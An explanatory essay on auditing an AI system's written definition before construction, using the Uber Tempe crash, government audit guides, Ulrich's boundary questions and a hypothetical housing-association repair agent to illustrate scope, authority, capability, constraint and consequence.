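# Auditing the definition of an AI system before it is built: scope, authority, capability, constraints and consequences

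## The five questions and where auditing before construction comes from

A pre-construction audit is a structured check of a system's written definition before anyone builds it. For an AI system, the auditor looks for answers to five questions: what the system is for, who may let it act, what it can do, what stops it, and what happens if it goes wrong. Because there is no software to run yet, the auditor can only examine documents and question the people who wrote them. Pre-deployment evaluation tests a system after it is built but before it is released, and a post-hoc audit examines a system already in use.

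A road accident in Arizona illustrates what such an audit is meant to catch. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in the city of Tempe. The car was a modified Volvo running Uber's automated driving system with an operator on board, and Herzberg was walking her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar, camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her. But the software could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, according to WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019), and by the time it identified a bicycle moving into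 the car's path, 1.2 seconds before the crash, it was too late to brake safely.

The investigators wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In a longer passage that Streetsblog USA (2019) quoted, they explained that the software failed to predict Herzberg's goal because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. On this point the engineers had built what the design called for. A tester who compared the software with its specification might well have passed it, because the specification had no requirement about jaywalkers.

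"Built well" overstates the quality of the car. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the same investigation also found an operator who was probably distracted by streaming video, lax corporate governance and little public oversight. Fortune (2019) noted that the documents did not yet assign a cause. So nobody can conclude from the gap in the design alone that filling it would have saved Herzberg. But a reader of the design could in principle have found the gap before any car drove, though that is easier to say in hindsight.

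### The five elements

| Element | Definition | Question | A typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The tasks, users, settings and conditions its makers intend the system for, and those they do not | What is it for? | A list of intended uses with no list of excluded ones |
| Authority | The legal or organisational right to have the system act, and the named people who hold that right | Who may let it act? | "The business" approves, but no person does |
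| Capability | What the system can in fact do, given its model, tools, data, credentials and network access | What can it do? | A login that opens more than the task needs |
| Constraint | A limit on what the system may do, in terms that make a breach detectable | What stops it? | "Act responsibly", which nobody can check |
| Consequence | An effect on people, property or institutions, including effects of failure and misuse | What happens if it goes wrong? | Losses to the owner, and none to anyone else |

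Searches turn up no published standard or founding paper called "system-construction audit framework". The five-part list organizes older methods, which have their own sources, and has no official standing.

The elements are easy to confuse, and much of the auditor's work is telling them apart. Suppose a housing association plans an agent, an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal and acts on other systems through tools. It will read tenants' repair requests and book contractors. To make bookings it needs a login to the contractor database, and suppose that this login also allows payments. The agent then has the capability to pay people, but nobody has given it the authority to do so. Quite possibly nobody has noticed this capability, because it came with the login needed for bookings.

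A rule that the agent must not book work above £500 without a manager's approval is a constraint, because anyone with the booking records can see a breach. Whether the rule prevents a breach depends on an enforcement point, the place in the system or the organisation that applies the limit. The booking database is an enforcement point if it rejects unapproved orders above £500, but if the rule exists only in the agent's instructions, the association is relying on the agent to follow it.

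For a similar reason, the scope needs to state what the agent does not handle. Tenants will write to whatever address answers them, so the agent will eventually receive a report of a gas leak unless the definition excludes such reports and directs them elsewhere. If the agent misreads a message, the first person affected is the tenant, who has no part in the project.

### What the auditor reads, and what can be wrong with it

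The statement of purpose should define the system's scope. To establish authority, the auditor needs a document that names who is responsible and the legal basis for the system's actions, such as a statute, a contract or an internal policy. Most constraints are in the requirements, which list what the system must and must not do. The plan of tools and permissions is usually better evidence of capability than the requirements, because a permission can allow actions beyond those the engineers wanted it for. Even so, the plan supports only a forecast, because an AI model's behaviour is hard to predict from a plan. If no document covers the consequences, the auditor has to work them out from the other documents, and engineers have a family of methods for this called hazard analysis.

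An auditor may find any of four kinds of gap in these documents. The Tempe car can illustrate all four, though two of the examples require stretching the facts a little.

A *missing* element is one on which the definition is silent, as the design was on people who cross away from crosswalks.

An *ambiguous* element is one that two competent engineers could read differently and build differently. For example, a requirement that the car yield to pedestrians leaves unclear whether someone pushing a bicycle counts as one. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle, so this kind of ambiguity would have mattered in her case, though there is no evidence that ambiguous wording in Uber's specification caused the software to keep changing its label for her.

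A *contradictory* definition contains statements that make sense individually but not together. According to Fortune's (2018) report on the NTSB's preliminary findings, Uber disabled Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the car was in autonomous mode, to avoid erratic behaviour, and relied on the operator to step in. But the system had no means of alerting the operator, although its software recognised 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. These choices were not strictly contradictory, since an operator who never looked away might have coped, but they made the operator responsible for emergencies that the system could detect but not report.

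The last kind is an element *stated but not enforced*. A duty to watch the road belongs here if no person or system checks that the operator is watching.

Some defects in a system's definition are harder to find than others. An auditor can find an ambiguity by reading carefully, a contradiction by comparing documents, and an unenforced rule by asking where it is enforced. Missing elements are the hardest to find, because rereading a document doesn't reveal what its writers never thought of. To find them, an auditor needs something from outside the document, either a list from earlier projects or a person who sees the matter differently. Government auditors developed the first approach, and the systems thinker Werner Ulrich developed the second.

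### Auditing systems under development

Auditors were examining unbuilt computer systems long before AI agents became a concern. In 1984 the Canadian government issued a policy notice telling departments to carry out "pre-implementation audits" of all major systems under development. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Guide To The Audit Systems Under Development* (1991), a working draft, quotes the reasons: projects were notorious for overruns, finished systems did not meet users' requirements, and designers had skimped on controls.

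Ruthberg, Fisher and colleagues wrote the National Bureau of Standards' *Guide to Auditing for Controls and Security* (1988) for US federal auditors with at least two years' experience of computer audits. The guide rests on a distinction between auditing a running system and auditing one under development. An auditor of a running system can examine the transactions it has processed and judge the controls by their results, whereas an auditor of a system under development has no system or data and must judge the controls without seeing them work. The argument for auditing during development despite this handicap is cost. According to studies that the guide does not name alongside the figure, correcting an operational system costs roughly 50 to 100 times as much as building in the control during development. It is plausible that later correction costs more, but the multiplier deserves less trust,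 and there is no reason to apply it to AI systems, where changing an instruction may cost very little and retraining a model a great deal.

The Bureau divided a system's life into six phases and gave the auditor work in each.

| Phase | What the project does | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Establishes a need and compares solutions, including ones without a computer | Reviews the needs statement, feasibility study, risk analysis and cost/benefit analysis; decides how far to stay involved |
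| Definition | Sets functional, security and control requirements; plans the project and its audit | Reviews the initiation documents and the new plans; interviews the main participants |
| System design | Specifies the solution closely enough for programmers to code from | Reviews the specifications, test plans and updated risk analysis, and may contribute to them |
| Programming and training | Writes code and manuals; tests units of code | Reviews the manuals, revised test plans and installation plan |
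| Evaluation and acceptance | Tests the whole system; a responsible official accepts it | Reviews the test and security evaluation report |
| Installation and operation | Runs, maintains and changes the system | Carries out periodic reviews |

Programming starts in the fourth phase, so a pre-construction audit corresponds to the first three. In the first phase, the auditor aims to ensure that the need is real and that meeting it justifies the cost, and considers whether a computer system is the right solution at all. The Bureau did not expect auditors to cover every system or phase, and told them to choose based on need and risk.

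The guide covers some of the five elements better than others. The needs statement covers scope. The guide sorts control objectives under six headings, of which legal requirements and management policies bear on authority, and internal controls and audit trails bear on constraints. Consequences are covered by a risk analysis, but the National Bureau of Standards defined computer-generated risk as potential loss or damage to an organisation, which leaves it unclear where Herzberg fits. Capability gets the weakest coverage. The functional requirements describe what a system must do, which for a payroll program of the 1980s was a fair indication of what it could do. That is not true of an agent with a general-purpose model and a broad set of credentials, so an auditor who followed the 1988 guide exactly could miss the housing association's payment login.

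The guide warned that quality checks may be perfunctory and give only an illusion of quality, as when peer review becomes a formality with little criticism and no correction. It told auditors to ask managers how they knew their products were good, apart from personal assurances by the systems staff, and then to look for physical evidence that the checks worked.

The Canadian guide has seven stages, one more than the American guide, and an auditor may return to the same project at each stage. The auditor assesses how well the project is run, whether the system will protect the integrity of its data, and whether managers will be able to control its operation. The last two assessments depend on documented controls, which don't exist yet at initiation, so the auditor can review only the project itself at that stage and begins reviewing controls with the feasibility study.

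For each stage that follows, the Treasury Board of Canada lists "key risks", which are in effect gaps that auditors should expect. The first risks listed for initiation are a vague problem and a vague project scope. At the feasibility stage, users or operators may fail to specify the controls they need. Two of the risks concern the definition's readers more than its text. Users have trouble checking their own stated needs in a very long document, and senior managers may approve the feasibility stage with little scrutiny because it has cost so little so far. Both risks would weaken any audit that treats a signature as proof that the signer has read and understood the document.

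### The auditor who helps with the design

An auditor who finds a gap in a plan will naturally want to suggest a fix. This causes difficulty later, when the same auditor has to judge whether the fix works.

Under the American guide, auditors could recommend controls to the design team and remain independent if they did so through formal correspondence. This seems optimistic. A letter usefully records who proposed what, but the auditor who wrote it still has a reason to find two years later that the proposal worked. The guide's table of duties even lets auditors contribute to the specifications they review.

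The Treasury Board of Canada separated auditors from the project more strictly. Auditors attend project meetings but stay outside the project team. They may advise on controls by letter or report, but must always resist taking part in the design. They do not test the system, though they may repeat selected tests to support their conclusions. Once the system is in operation, different auditors normally take over. This change does more for independence than any rule about letters and reports, but according to the Board's guide, the new auditors have to learn the system again, and the loss of efficiency offsets the gain in objectivity.

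India's state auditors later adopted much of this, some of it nearly word for word. The *IT Audit Manual* of the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) of India followed a 2003 request that government departments involve auditors while systems were still under development. It describes the auditor as a "keen observer", not a consultant, and has auditors tell the department that their involvement does not certify the system, which remains open to future audit. It also advises auditors to stay away from projects with no discernible method and poor documentation, because commenting on such systems would be extremely risky. The advice is understandable, but it makes an early audit least likely for the projects that most need one.

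Government guidance on AI still recommends keeping records. The Australian Government's *Statement 4*, part of a technical standard for AI, suggests making systems auditable through measures such as tracing decisions from requirements through to operational impacts, and recording who modified a system, under what authority and why.

### Ulrich's boundary questions

All these auditors check a system largely against needs that its sponsors and users have stated. Werner Ulrich, a social scientist and philosopher who taught at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, was more interested in who gets to state those needs. He set out his method, critical systems heuristics, in a 1983 book. Its central idea is the boundary judgment, the choice of which facts and values count as relevant. Ulrich explains in *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)* that any claim about a problem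 or its solution depends on a prior judgment of this kind. People often make it without noticing, and it always serves some people better than others.

To bring these choices into the open, Ulrich wrote twelve questions in four groups. He sets them out in full in Ulrich (2022), in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, and in shortened form they run as follows:

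- Motivation: Who is the client or beneficiary? What is the purpose? What is the measure of success?
- Power: Who is the decision-maker, meaning the person able to change that measure? What resources does the decision-maker control? What conditions lie outside that control?
- Knowledge: Who counts as an expert? What kind of expertise counts? What do those involved take to be the guarantee of success?
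- Legitimacy: Who speaks for people whom the plan affects but does not involve? What frees those people from the premises and promises of the ones who are involved? Whose worldview prevails?

Each question has two versions, one about what is the case and one about what ought to be. According to Ulrich, the two answers usually differ, and the difference points to an issue the planners have not resolved.

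An outsider can use the questions without matching the planners' expertise. Ulrich gives the example of a scheme to bring new crops or farming practices to a poor district of Guyana. Without disputing the agronomy, a resident can ask which local people will have the means and skills to adopt the new method. The planners then have to defend a choice of beneficiaries that they may not have known they had made. The questions also work on software. Belshaw, in *Consequences have boundaries*, gives the example of a university that uses generative AI to speed up feedback to students and counts faster turnaround as success, without asking whether faster feedback was what students needed. Becker, in *Critical Systems Thinking and Design*, describes how he and his co-authors combined Ulrich's questions with a standard method of requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system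 must do.

The obvious use in an audit is to find missing elements. If someone had asked at Uber who spoke for people affected by the test drives but not involved in them, the answer would have had to include pedestrians, and the next question would have been where they cross the road. This is a guess about one case, not evidence that the method works in general.

The questions cover scope well, through the client, the purpose and the measure of success. They cover part of authority, and go further than the auditors' manuals by including who ought to decide as well as who does, but they do not require a named official or a legal basis. They address who bears the consequences well but offer no procedure for tracing how a failure would produce them. They mostly leave out capability and constraint. The question about resources concerns what the decision-maker controls, and nothing in the list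 would lead an auditor to check a login's permissions or look for an enforcement point. The three questions about knowledge, however, have no counterpart among the five elements. An auditor of the Tempe car could have used them to ask whose knowledge of how people cross roads had gone into the design.

Ulrich's method helps people see their own assumptions and each other's, and the decision between those assumptions is then a matter for legitimate, democratic procedures. He denies that any method, including his own, could find the right boundaries. He also concedes that his works better combined with other approaches than alone. A former student who had used the questions in interviews for a master's project told him that people liked the idea but found the wording inaccessible. Ulrich replied that the questions were as long as they needed to be, and that most people manage with the short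 versions once they understand the intent.

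## How an audit before construction differs from an audit of a finished system

Before a system is built, an auditor can use Ulrich's questions to work out who might suffer from its mistakes, but can't learn how often it makes them, because that requires running it. Most of the differences between the three kinds of audit follow from whether there is a system to run.

| | Pre-construction audit | Pre-deployment evaluation | Post-hoc audit |
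|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | The written definition and the people who wrote it | The built system, test results and documents | The system in use, its records and the people it has affected |
| Questions the auditor can answer | Is the purpose clear? Who approved it? Does each limit have an enforcement point? Should anyone build this? | How often does it fail under test conditions, and for whom? Do its limits hold under attack? | How do people really use it? Whom has it harmed? |
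| Cost of acting on a finding | Often a change to a document; sometimes the end of the project | Repair or retraining, and a later release | Repair, disruption to users, and harm that no repair undoes |
| Who can carry it out | Staff, or outsiders whom the organisation invites | Staff, or outsiders with access to the system | Staff, invited outsiders and regulators; also journalists and researchers, if they can see the outputs |

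External auditors have the least access before a system is built. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) points out that external auditors can often reach only a model's outputs, because companies protect the training data as a trade secret. Before construction there are no outputs either, so external auditors see only what the organisation chooses to give them. Employees see more, but they share an interest with the organisation they are auditing, and the paper acknowledges that this makes independence difficult.

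### A finding that needed a working system

UK police forces look for suspects by comparing a photograph with custody photographs in the Police National Database, which the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes as a national intelligence system. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the database holds more than 19 million custody photographs. At the Home Office's request, the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested version 5.5 of the Cognitec software that makes the comparison. The police were already using the software, so this was a post-hoc audit.

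The laboratory measured the false positive identification rate, which is how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns somebody else as a match. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the rate at a lower setting of the software was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. Rates may differ at other settings, so these figures do not describe every search the police run.

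No auditor could have got these numbers from a document. A well-read auditor might have suspected a difference, because an external audit in 2018, which Raji and colleagues describe, had found large gaps in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men in face-analysis software. That suspicion would have justified writing a test by group into the definition, with a maximum acceptable difference and a named person to act on the result, but the auditor still could not have known whether the gap was twofold or a hundredfold.

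The measurement required a built system and suitable photographs, but the system did not have to be in use. The Home Office has also had the laboratory do a pre-deployment evaluation of an algorithm from another company, IDEMIA, which it intends to use in a new national facial matching service. But one fact emerged only because the police had used the software. Wilding and Boffey report that forces successfully lobbied to use a system with a known bias, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A laboratory test would not have revealed that preference, and I doubt anyone would have put it in a specification.

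In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said that nobody had told her office about the bias in police facial recognition until the week before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that the office then pressed for "urgent clarity". The Home Office replied, in Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias and would test it early in 2026. It had also asked the police inspectorate and the forensic science regulator to review how police use facial recognition.

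An auditor with only the plans could have raised some of this by asking who would install updates and who would tell the regulator about bad results. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police database still used version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the company had reached version 5.9. Cognitec's marketing manager says the upgrades in between significantly reduced bias, though a vendor's claims about its own product deserve some caution.

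### Which stages can run before anything exists

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, divided an internal audit into five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Employees carry out the audit during development and finish it before launch. The paper illustrates the process with two imaginary projects: a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth and a tool that screens for child abuse.

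During scoping, the auditors start from the product requirements and the organisation's stated principles. They look at similar systems elsewhere, then write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact. They should have minimal contact with the system at this stage, so they can do all of this work before the system exists.

Most of the mapping can also be done before construction. The auditors identify who is working on the project and who could act on their findings, interview those people, and begin an FMEA, a list of the ways each part can fail. For the photo booth, they would notice before anyone builds a smile detector that the camera may ignore people with autism, or people from cultures with other norms about smiling. The auditors also review the engineering and any earlier versions, but only as far as a design or an earlier version exists.

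During artifact collection, the auditors check that the project has the documents it should have. One is a datasheet, which describes what a dataset contains and how it was collected. If the team has already chosen its data, an auditor can read the datasheet before training starts. For example, 77.8% of the people in the smile detector's dataset are 45 or younger, which is worth raising early. A model card reports how a trained model performs for different groups, so most of it can't be written until the model is trained.

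Auditors of a finished system test it with inputs that they expect to cause failures. They then rate each risk by its severity, which they take from the earlier interviews and the social impact assessment, and its likelihood, which they take from the tests. Before construction there is no system to test, so an auditor can judge how bad a failure would be but can only guess how often it would happen.

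In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the test results with the organisation's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The photo booth company might retrain its detector on more varied faces, or leave the automatic trigger off unless a customer turns it on. The child abuse project might stall or end. But the auditors had already written down during the mapping stage that a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child dead, so there seems to be little reason to wait for test results before deciding whether to build such a tool.

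Both projects are imaginary, so they show how the process would run but not that it works. The process also depends on documents that may not exist. Raji and colleagues note that AI teams work in quick cycles and may never write their requirements down, in which case auditors have to get the team to write them afterwards or do it themselves. An auditor working before construction can't proceed without written requirements. The process dates from 2020 and uses single models as its examples, and its documents don't include a list of tools and credentials, so it is as weak on capability as the American guide of 1988.

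### Assurance instead of audit

Some researchers would not call a check before construction an audit. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish between audit and assurance, as accountants do. They define an audit as an examination of what a system produces, mostly after deployment, that aims to find fault. Assurance also examines how people made the system, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. They concede that other writers, including Raji and colleagues, use "audit" for much of what they themselves call assurance. Their insistence on examining the process matters more than the difference in vocabulary, because the process is the only thing anyone can examine before construction.

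Their assessor comes from outside the team and interviews people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to members of the communities the system affects. The interviews cover every stage of the system's life, starting with the "value proposition", when the organisation decides what problem to solve and whether AI would improve on the present arrangement. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, and grades process and outcomes separately on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For example, a team that never considered how people do the task today gets the lowest process grade for organisational feasibility. The final report gives the whole system one of four ratings, including one for when the assessor had too little access to judge.

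Kim and colleagues tried this on two real systems. They interviewed four employees about a system that tagged business documents at a large private firm. They also interviewed seven people, including three end-users, about a system that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance.

The document tagger began with leaders who wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was feasible. Nobody adequately consulted the employees it was supposed to help. One of its designers described the result as "building something that no one was asking for", and the firm never deployed it. In the housing project, an end-user wanted to know the model's later effects but had no way to find out. Both projects had also lost people. The housing model had passed through three teams, and some interviewees struggled to answer questions about work they had done long before.

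The researchers conclude from this that an organisation with little money for assurance may get the most from it at the value proposition stage. That seems right for the document tagger, since a few conversations with its intended users might have ended the project before anyone trained a model. But the trial is weak evidence for early checks in general. Both examinations were retrospective, and it is easier to find a project's early mistake once you know that it failed. The researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so they barely tested the half of their framework that deals with outcomes. They also used interviews about the document tagger to design their grading scheme, then applied the scheme to the same system.

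Six practitioners who saw a ten-minute presentation of the framework were mostly positive about it. One thought it less applicable to general-purpose AI systems. Another could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. This may be the more serious problem for early audits by outsiders, who need the organisation to invite them.

### Audits that need agreed criteria first

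Kim and colleagues set their own standard of good practice, using earlier research and their experience of building AI systems. The "criterion audit" described in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) follows the model of financial auditing. An independent outside auditor checks a system against public criteria that come from a law or a standard, not from the auditor. Each criterion has to be specific enough for the auditor to decide from evidence whether the system meets it. The auditor must have standard training and accreditation, and at least part of the result becomes public.

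Lam and colleagues use the example of New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which requires an independent bias audit of software that employers use in hiring and promotion. The audit must at least cover disparate impact, meaning differences in how the software treats groups by race, ethnicity and sex. Lam and colleagues added criteria on governance and risk assessment, because the disparate impact figures depend on human choices, such as which data to analyse and what counts as a positive outcome. The company submits evidence, and the auditor verifies it, for instance by watching someone repeat a calculation.

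An auditor could apply only some of these criteria before construction. The auditor could check on the first day that someone is accountable for bias and has defined duties, but could check only later that this person has carried them out. The comparison between groups also has to wait, because it requires data that the software has processed.

The larger obstacle for pre-construction audits in general is the lack of agreed criteria for a good definition. Some criteria would be easy to write. If one required every constraint to name its enforcement point, two auditors checking the housing association's £500 limit ought to reach the same answer. But "the scope is complete" would be useless as a criterion, because no one can verify it from the document. Auditors can therefore use criteria to find missing elements only when the people who wrote the criteria foresaw what might be missing.

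Agreed criteria do not guarantee a strict audit. Lam and colleagues warn of opinion shopping, in which companies look for a lenient auditor, and note that the New York law doesn't require a tool to pass the audit. They disclose that they all work for a company that carries out these audits. This commercial interest makes their criticisms of auditing more credible than their praise.

### The cost of late fixes

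The National Bureau of Standards' multiplier for correcting a system already in operation is one of several such figures. The best known come from Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) reports them as follows: a requirements error that costs 1 unit to fix at once costs 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. Another of Boehm's curves, for large projects, rises about a hundredfold before delivery. The reasoning behind such figures is sensible enough, since changing one sentence in a specification can mean changing hundreds of lines of code and the related tests and manuals.

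Menzies and colleagues traced the evidence and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. One later paper listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's used data from real projects. Several of the others were made-up examples, and the steepest, which reached 1,000 units by the testing phase, had no source.

They then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had recorded their working time in minutes, and the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The researchers estimated the time per defect by dividing the time spent on a task, such as a review or a test, by the number of defects removed in it. This estimate includes the time spent finding a defect as well as correcting it.

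Errors in the requirements took a median of 13 minutes to fix if developers caught them in the first requirements review and 10 minutes if they caught them when testing individual units of code. The median was 33 minutes in integration testing, when the parts first run together, and 24 minutes in testing of the whole system. These times varied so widely that none of the differences was statistically significant. The only significant rise in the main analysis was for errors from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing, a threefold increase that is far smaller than fiftyfold.

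The study's data stop before delivery, so they do not cover the period the Bureau's claim is about. Menzies and colleagues answer that the classic studies found steep increases even before delivery, so a general effect should have shown up in the newer data too. This is a fair reply to Boehm's figures, but the study still does not measure the cost of correcting a system in use. The projects were mostly small, with a median length of about two months and a median team of six. All used the Team Software Process, a method with frequent reviews that comes from the employer of two of the researchers. The researchers allow that delay may still matter in very large systems, or in ones that need a high degree of assurance.

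None of these figures come from machine learning, but there is some reason to expect late fixes to be expensive there too. Raji and colleagues cite earlier work on how models mix their data sources, which prevents engineers from improving one part in isolation.

Much of the case for early audits doesn't depend on how long repairs take. Repair time doesn't measure harm done before the repair. If the police replaced their software in an afternoon, that wouldn't help a person the old software had already wrongly matched. Repair time also doesn't measure the waste in a project like the document tagger, which had no defect that anyone could have fixed in 13 minutes. Some early decisions are hard to reverse, and Menzies and colleagues themselves give the basic design of an aircraft carrier as an example. An auditor who asks early can also still talk to the people who made the decisions.

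These reasons apply much more to some gaps than to others. If the housing association's agent words its replies to tenants badly, someone can notice in testing and change an instruction, so auditing the wording beforehand probably isn't worth the trouble. It is more worthwhile to audit whether the agent may make payments and where it sends reports of gas leaks, because the first mistake may do harm before anyone can correct it.

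## Scope and authority: what the system is for and who may let it act

Scope includes where the housing association's agent sends a report of a gas leak, and authority includes whether it may make payments. A team that writes anything down will probably say something about both. The problem for the auditor is that the wording often allows almost anything the agent might do, so nobody could later use it to show that the agent should not have answered a message or placed an order.

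### How to notice that a system has left its scope

Suppose the association's first draft reads, "The assistant will help tenants with their repairs and improve our service." An agent could argue with a contractor about an unpaid invoice, or tell a tenant how to rewire a socket, and arguably be helping with repairs. A more useful draft covers five things and specifies, for each, what evidence would show that the system had departed from it.

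| Part of the scope | What the definition could state | What would show a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Turn a tenant's written repair request into a booking with an approved contractor | A booking with no request behind it, or with a contractor who is not on the list |
| Users | Current tenants and the staff of the repairs desk | A request from someone who is not on the tenancy register |
| Setting | Homes that the association owns; written messages in English | A booking for any other address |
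| Exclusions | Gas, fire and flooding go to the emergency line; rent and complaints go to staff | A sample of messages, which staff read each week and compare with what the agent did |
| Stop conditions | Hand over to staff after two failed attempts to book | A third attempt in the log |

The exclusions are the hardest of these to enforce. A tenant may write that the kitchen smells of rotten eggs without mentioning gas, and an agent that misses the hint will log an ordinary repair. Its own records would then show nothing wrong, so the table lists a staff review of a sample of the original messages, including ones the agent treated as routine.

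The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. *Map*, the playbook for the part of the framework that deals with context, recommends that organisations record the system's intended purpose, the types of user and their expectations, the setting and the relevant laws. It then recommends defining the specific task and documenting the "settings, environments and conditions" outside the intended use.

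NIST prefers a narrow scope. It considers the risks of a chatbot that gives template replies along a fixed path much easier to map, measure and manage than those of an open-ended chatbot that talks to the public on the internet. This is hard to dispute, but a narrow system gives no help to a tenant whose problem doesn't fit the path.

One of the playbook's own examples would fail an audit. NIST offers "the system shall respect the privacy of its users" as a system requirement, but it is ambiguous, and nobody could show that the system had broken it. "Delete each tenant's messages 12 months after the repair" would be a start. NIST also expects people to reuse, repurpose and misuse widely deployed AI tools whatever their makers intended, and suggests that organisations document which uses count as "off-label". Staff can then compare actual uses with that record, though it does not prevent off-label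 use.

The stop condition in the table ends one booking. NIST also suggests a stop condition for the whole project, a maximum level of risk above which the organisation will not deploy the system or will retire it early. If mapping the risks is too difficult, the organisation may decide not to go ahead. NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework and will update the playbook afterwards, so the details may change.

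A purpose statement can also commit an agency to a technology too early. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 9*, part of the Australian technical standard for AI, requires agencies to describe the problem without naming a technology, and then compare AI with other solutions. "Tenants wait nine days for a first reply" leaves open the option of hiring another person for the repairs desk, which "we need an AI agent for repairs" rules out.

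### Legal power, delegation and permission

People use "authorised" for at least three different things, and a definition can have one of them without the others.

Legal power is the organisation's right to take the decision, and it may come from a statute or a contract. Delegation is the organisation's internal decision about who holds that power and whether they may pass it on. Permission is what the system may do, set separately for each action.

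The housing association's contracts let it order repairs. Its board may have let the repairs manager approve work up to a certain sum without considering whether the manager could let software approve any of it. The agent's permission to book work below £500 depends on both the contracts and what the board let the manager approve. An auditor can trace this permission back by asking who granted it, who gave that person the right to grant it, and what law or contract the organisation relies on. If any step is missing, everything that depends on it is unauthorised, even if someone set up the agent's login carefully.

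Public bodies' legal powers often come with conditions. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability* guidance asks agencies at the design stage how they will keep an AI system within the decision-maker's discretion and the legislation that confers authority, and how the design will ensure that the decision-maker considers everything the law requires. For example, if a statute requires an official to consider hardship before recovering a debt, a system that sends the demand without any information about hardship omits a step the official is legally required to take.

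Permission needs more thought for an agent than for older software, because an agent is pointless if a person has to approve every action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a research leader's email, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each reply, she might as well write them herself, and if she only reviews patterns afterwards, the agent may already have done damage. The paper argues that she should set the rules, limits and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, and revise them after inspecting what it did.

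A manager can leave much of this unsaid when delegating to an employee, who has professional training and can ask what the manager meant. Baum and colleagues think that neither the training nor the ability to ask is a reliable safeguard with an AI agent, so the manager has to make the reasons explicit in advance. They also argue that whoever sets the rules must answer for the results, even without being at fault, because that person could have taken precautions. This is a philosophical argument that others may find harsh, and it can only apply if the definition names the person who sets the rules.

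### Whether the task needs an agent

In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), the requirements engineering researchers Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma turn some of this into two documents that an auditor could ask for. The Agency Justification Record addresses a recurring mistake they describe, building an agent where something simpler would do. The Agentic Delegation Policy addresses another, leaving an agent's authority implicit in prompts and tool settings.

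A team completes the Agency Justification Record before choosing an architecture. The record has six criteria, and a task that meets most of them is a good candidate for an agent. Arora and colleagues apply them to two imaginary systems. One would prepare hospital patients for discharge, with a coordinating program directing three smaller agents: one for medication, one for insurers and appointments, and one for drafting the patient's instructions. The other would review proposed changes to a company's software and post comments for the developers.

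| Criterion | Hospital discharge agent | Code review agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reliably set out the steps in advance | Met: the work is full of exceptions | Not met: most checks are predictable |
| The information is unstructured or ambiguous | Met: clinical notes, insurers' letters, unclear histories | Not met: structured code changes and explicit rules |
| The task requires action in other systems | Met: patient records and insurers' systems | Not met: read-only access to code changes |
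| Someone can tell whether the work is going well | Met: for example, a clinician signs off | Met: people can judge the comments |
| The team can limit the harm | Met: no discharge is final without a clinician | Met: a developer checks comments before they appear |
| The agent has a measurable advantage over something simpler | Met: a target of at least 20% fewer delays and medication errors over 90 patient episodes | Not met: little expected gain |

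The discharge agent passes, but the code review agent fails four criteria, so Arora and colleagues reject it in favour of a simpler design in which a model receives a prompt and returns comments. They want teams to keep the record of a rejection too, because it explains why the simpler design was chosen.

The sixth criterion differs from the others because nobody can know the agent's advantage before the agent exists. "Met" means only that the team has committed to a threshold and a way of measuring the advantage. This commitment is still useful because a team that has promised a 20% reduction will find it harder to call a 4% reduction a success. The team behind the document tagger that nobody had asked for would have had trouble completing this line of the form.

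There are also four conditions that rule out an agent however many criteria the task meets:

- a fixed workflow already does the job adequately;
- nobody can verify the outcomes;
- the actions are irreversible or high-stakes;
- the design has several agents because this looks neat, without demonstrated gains.

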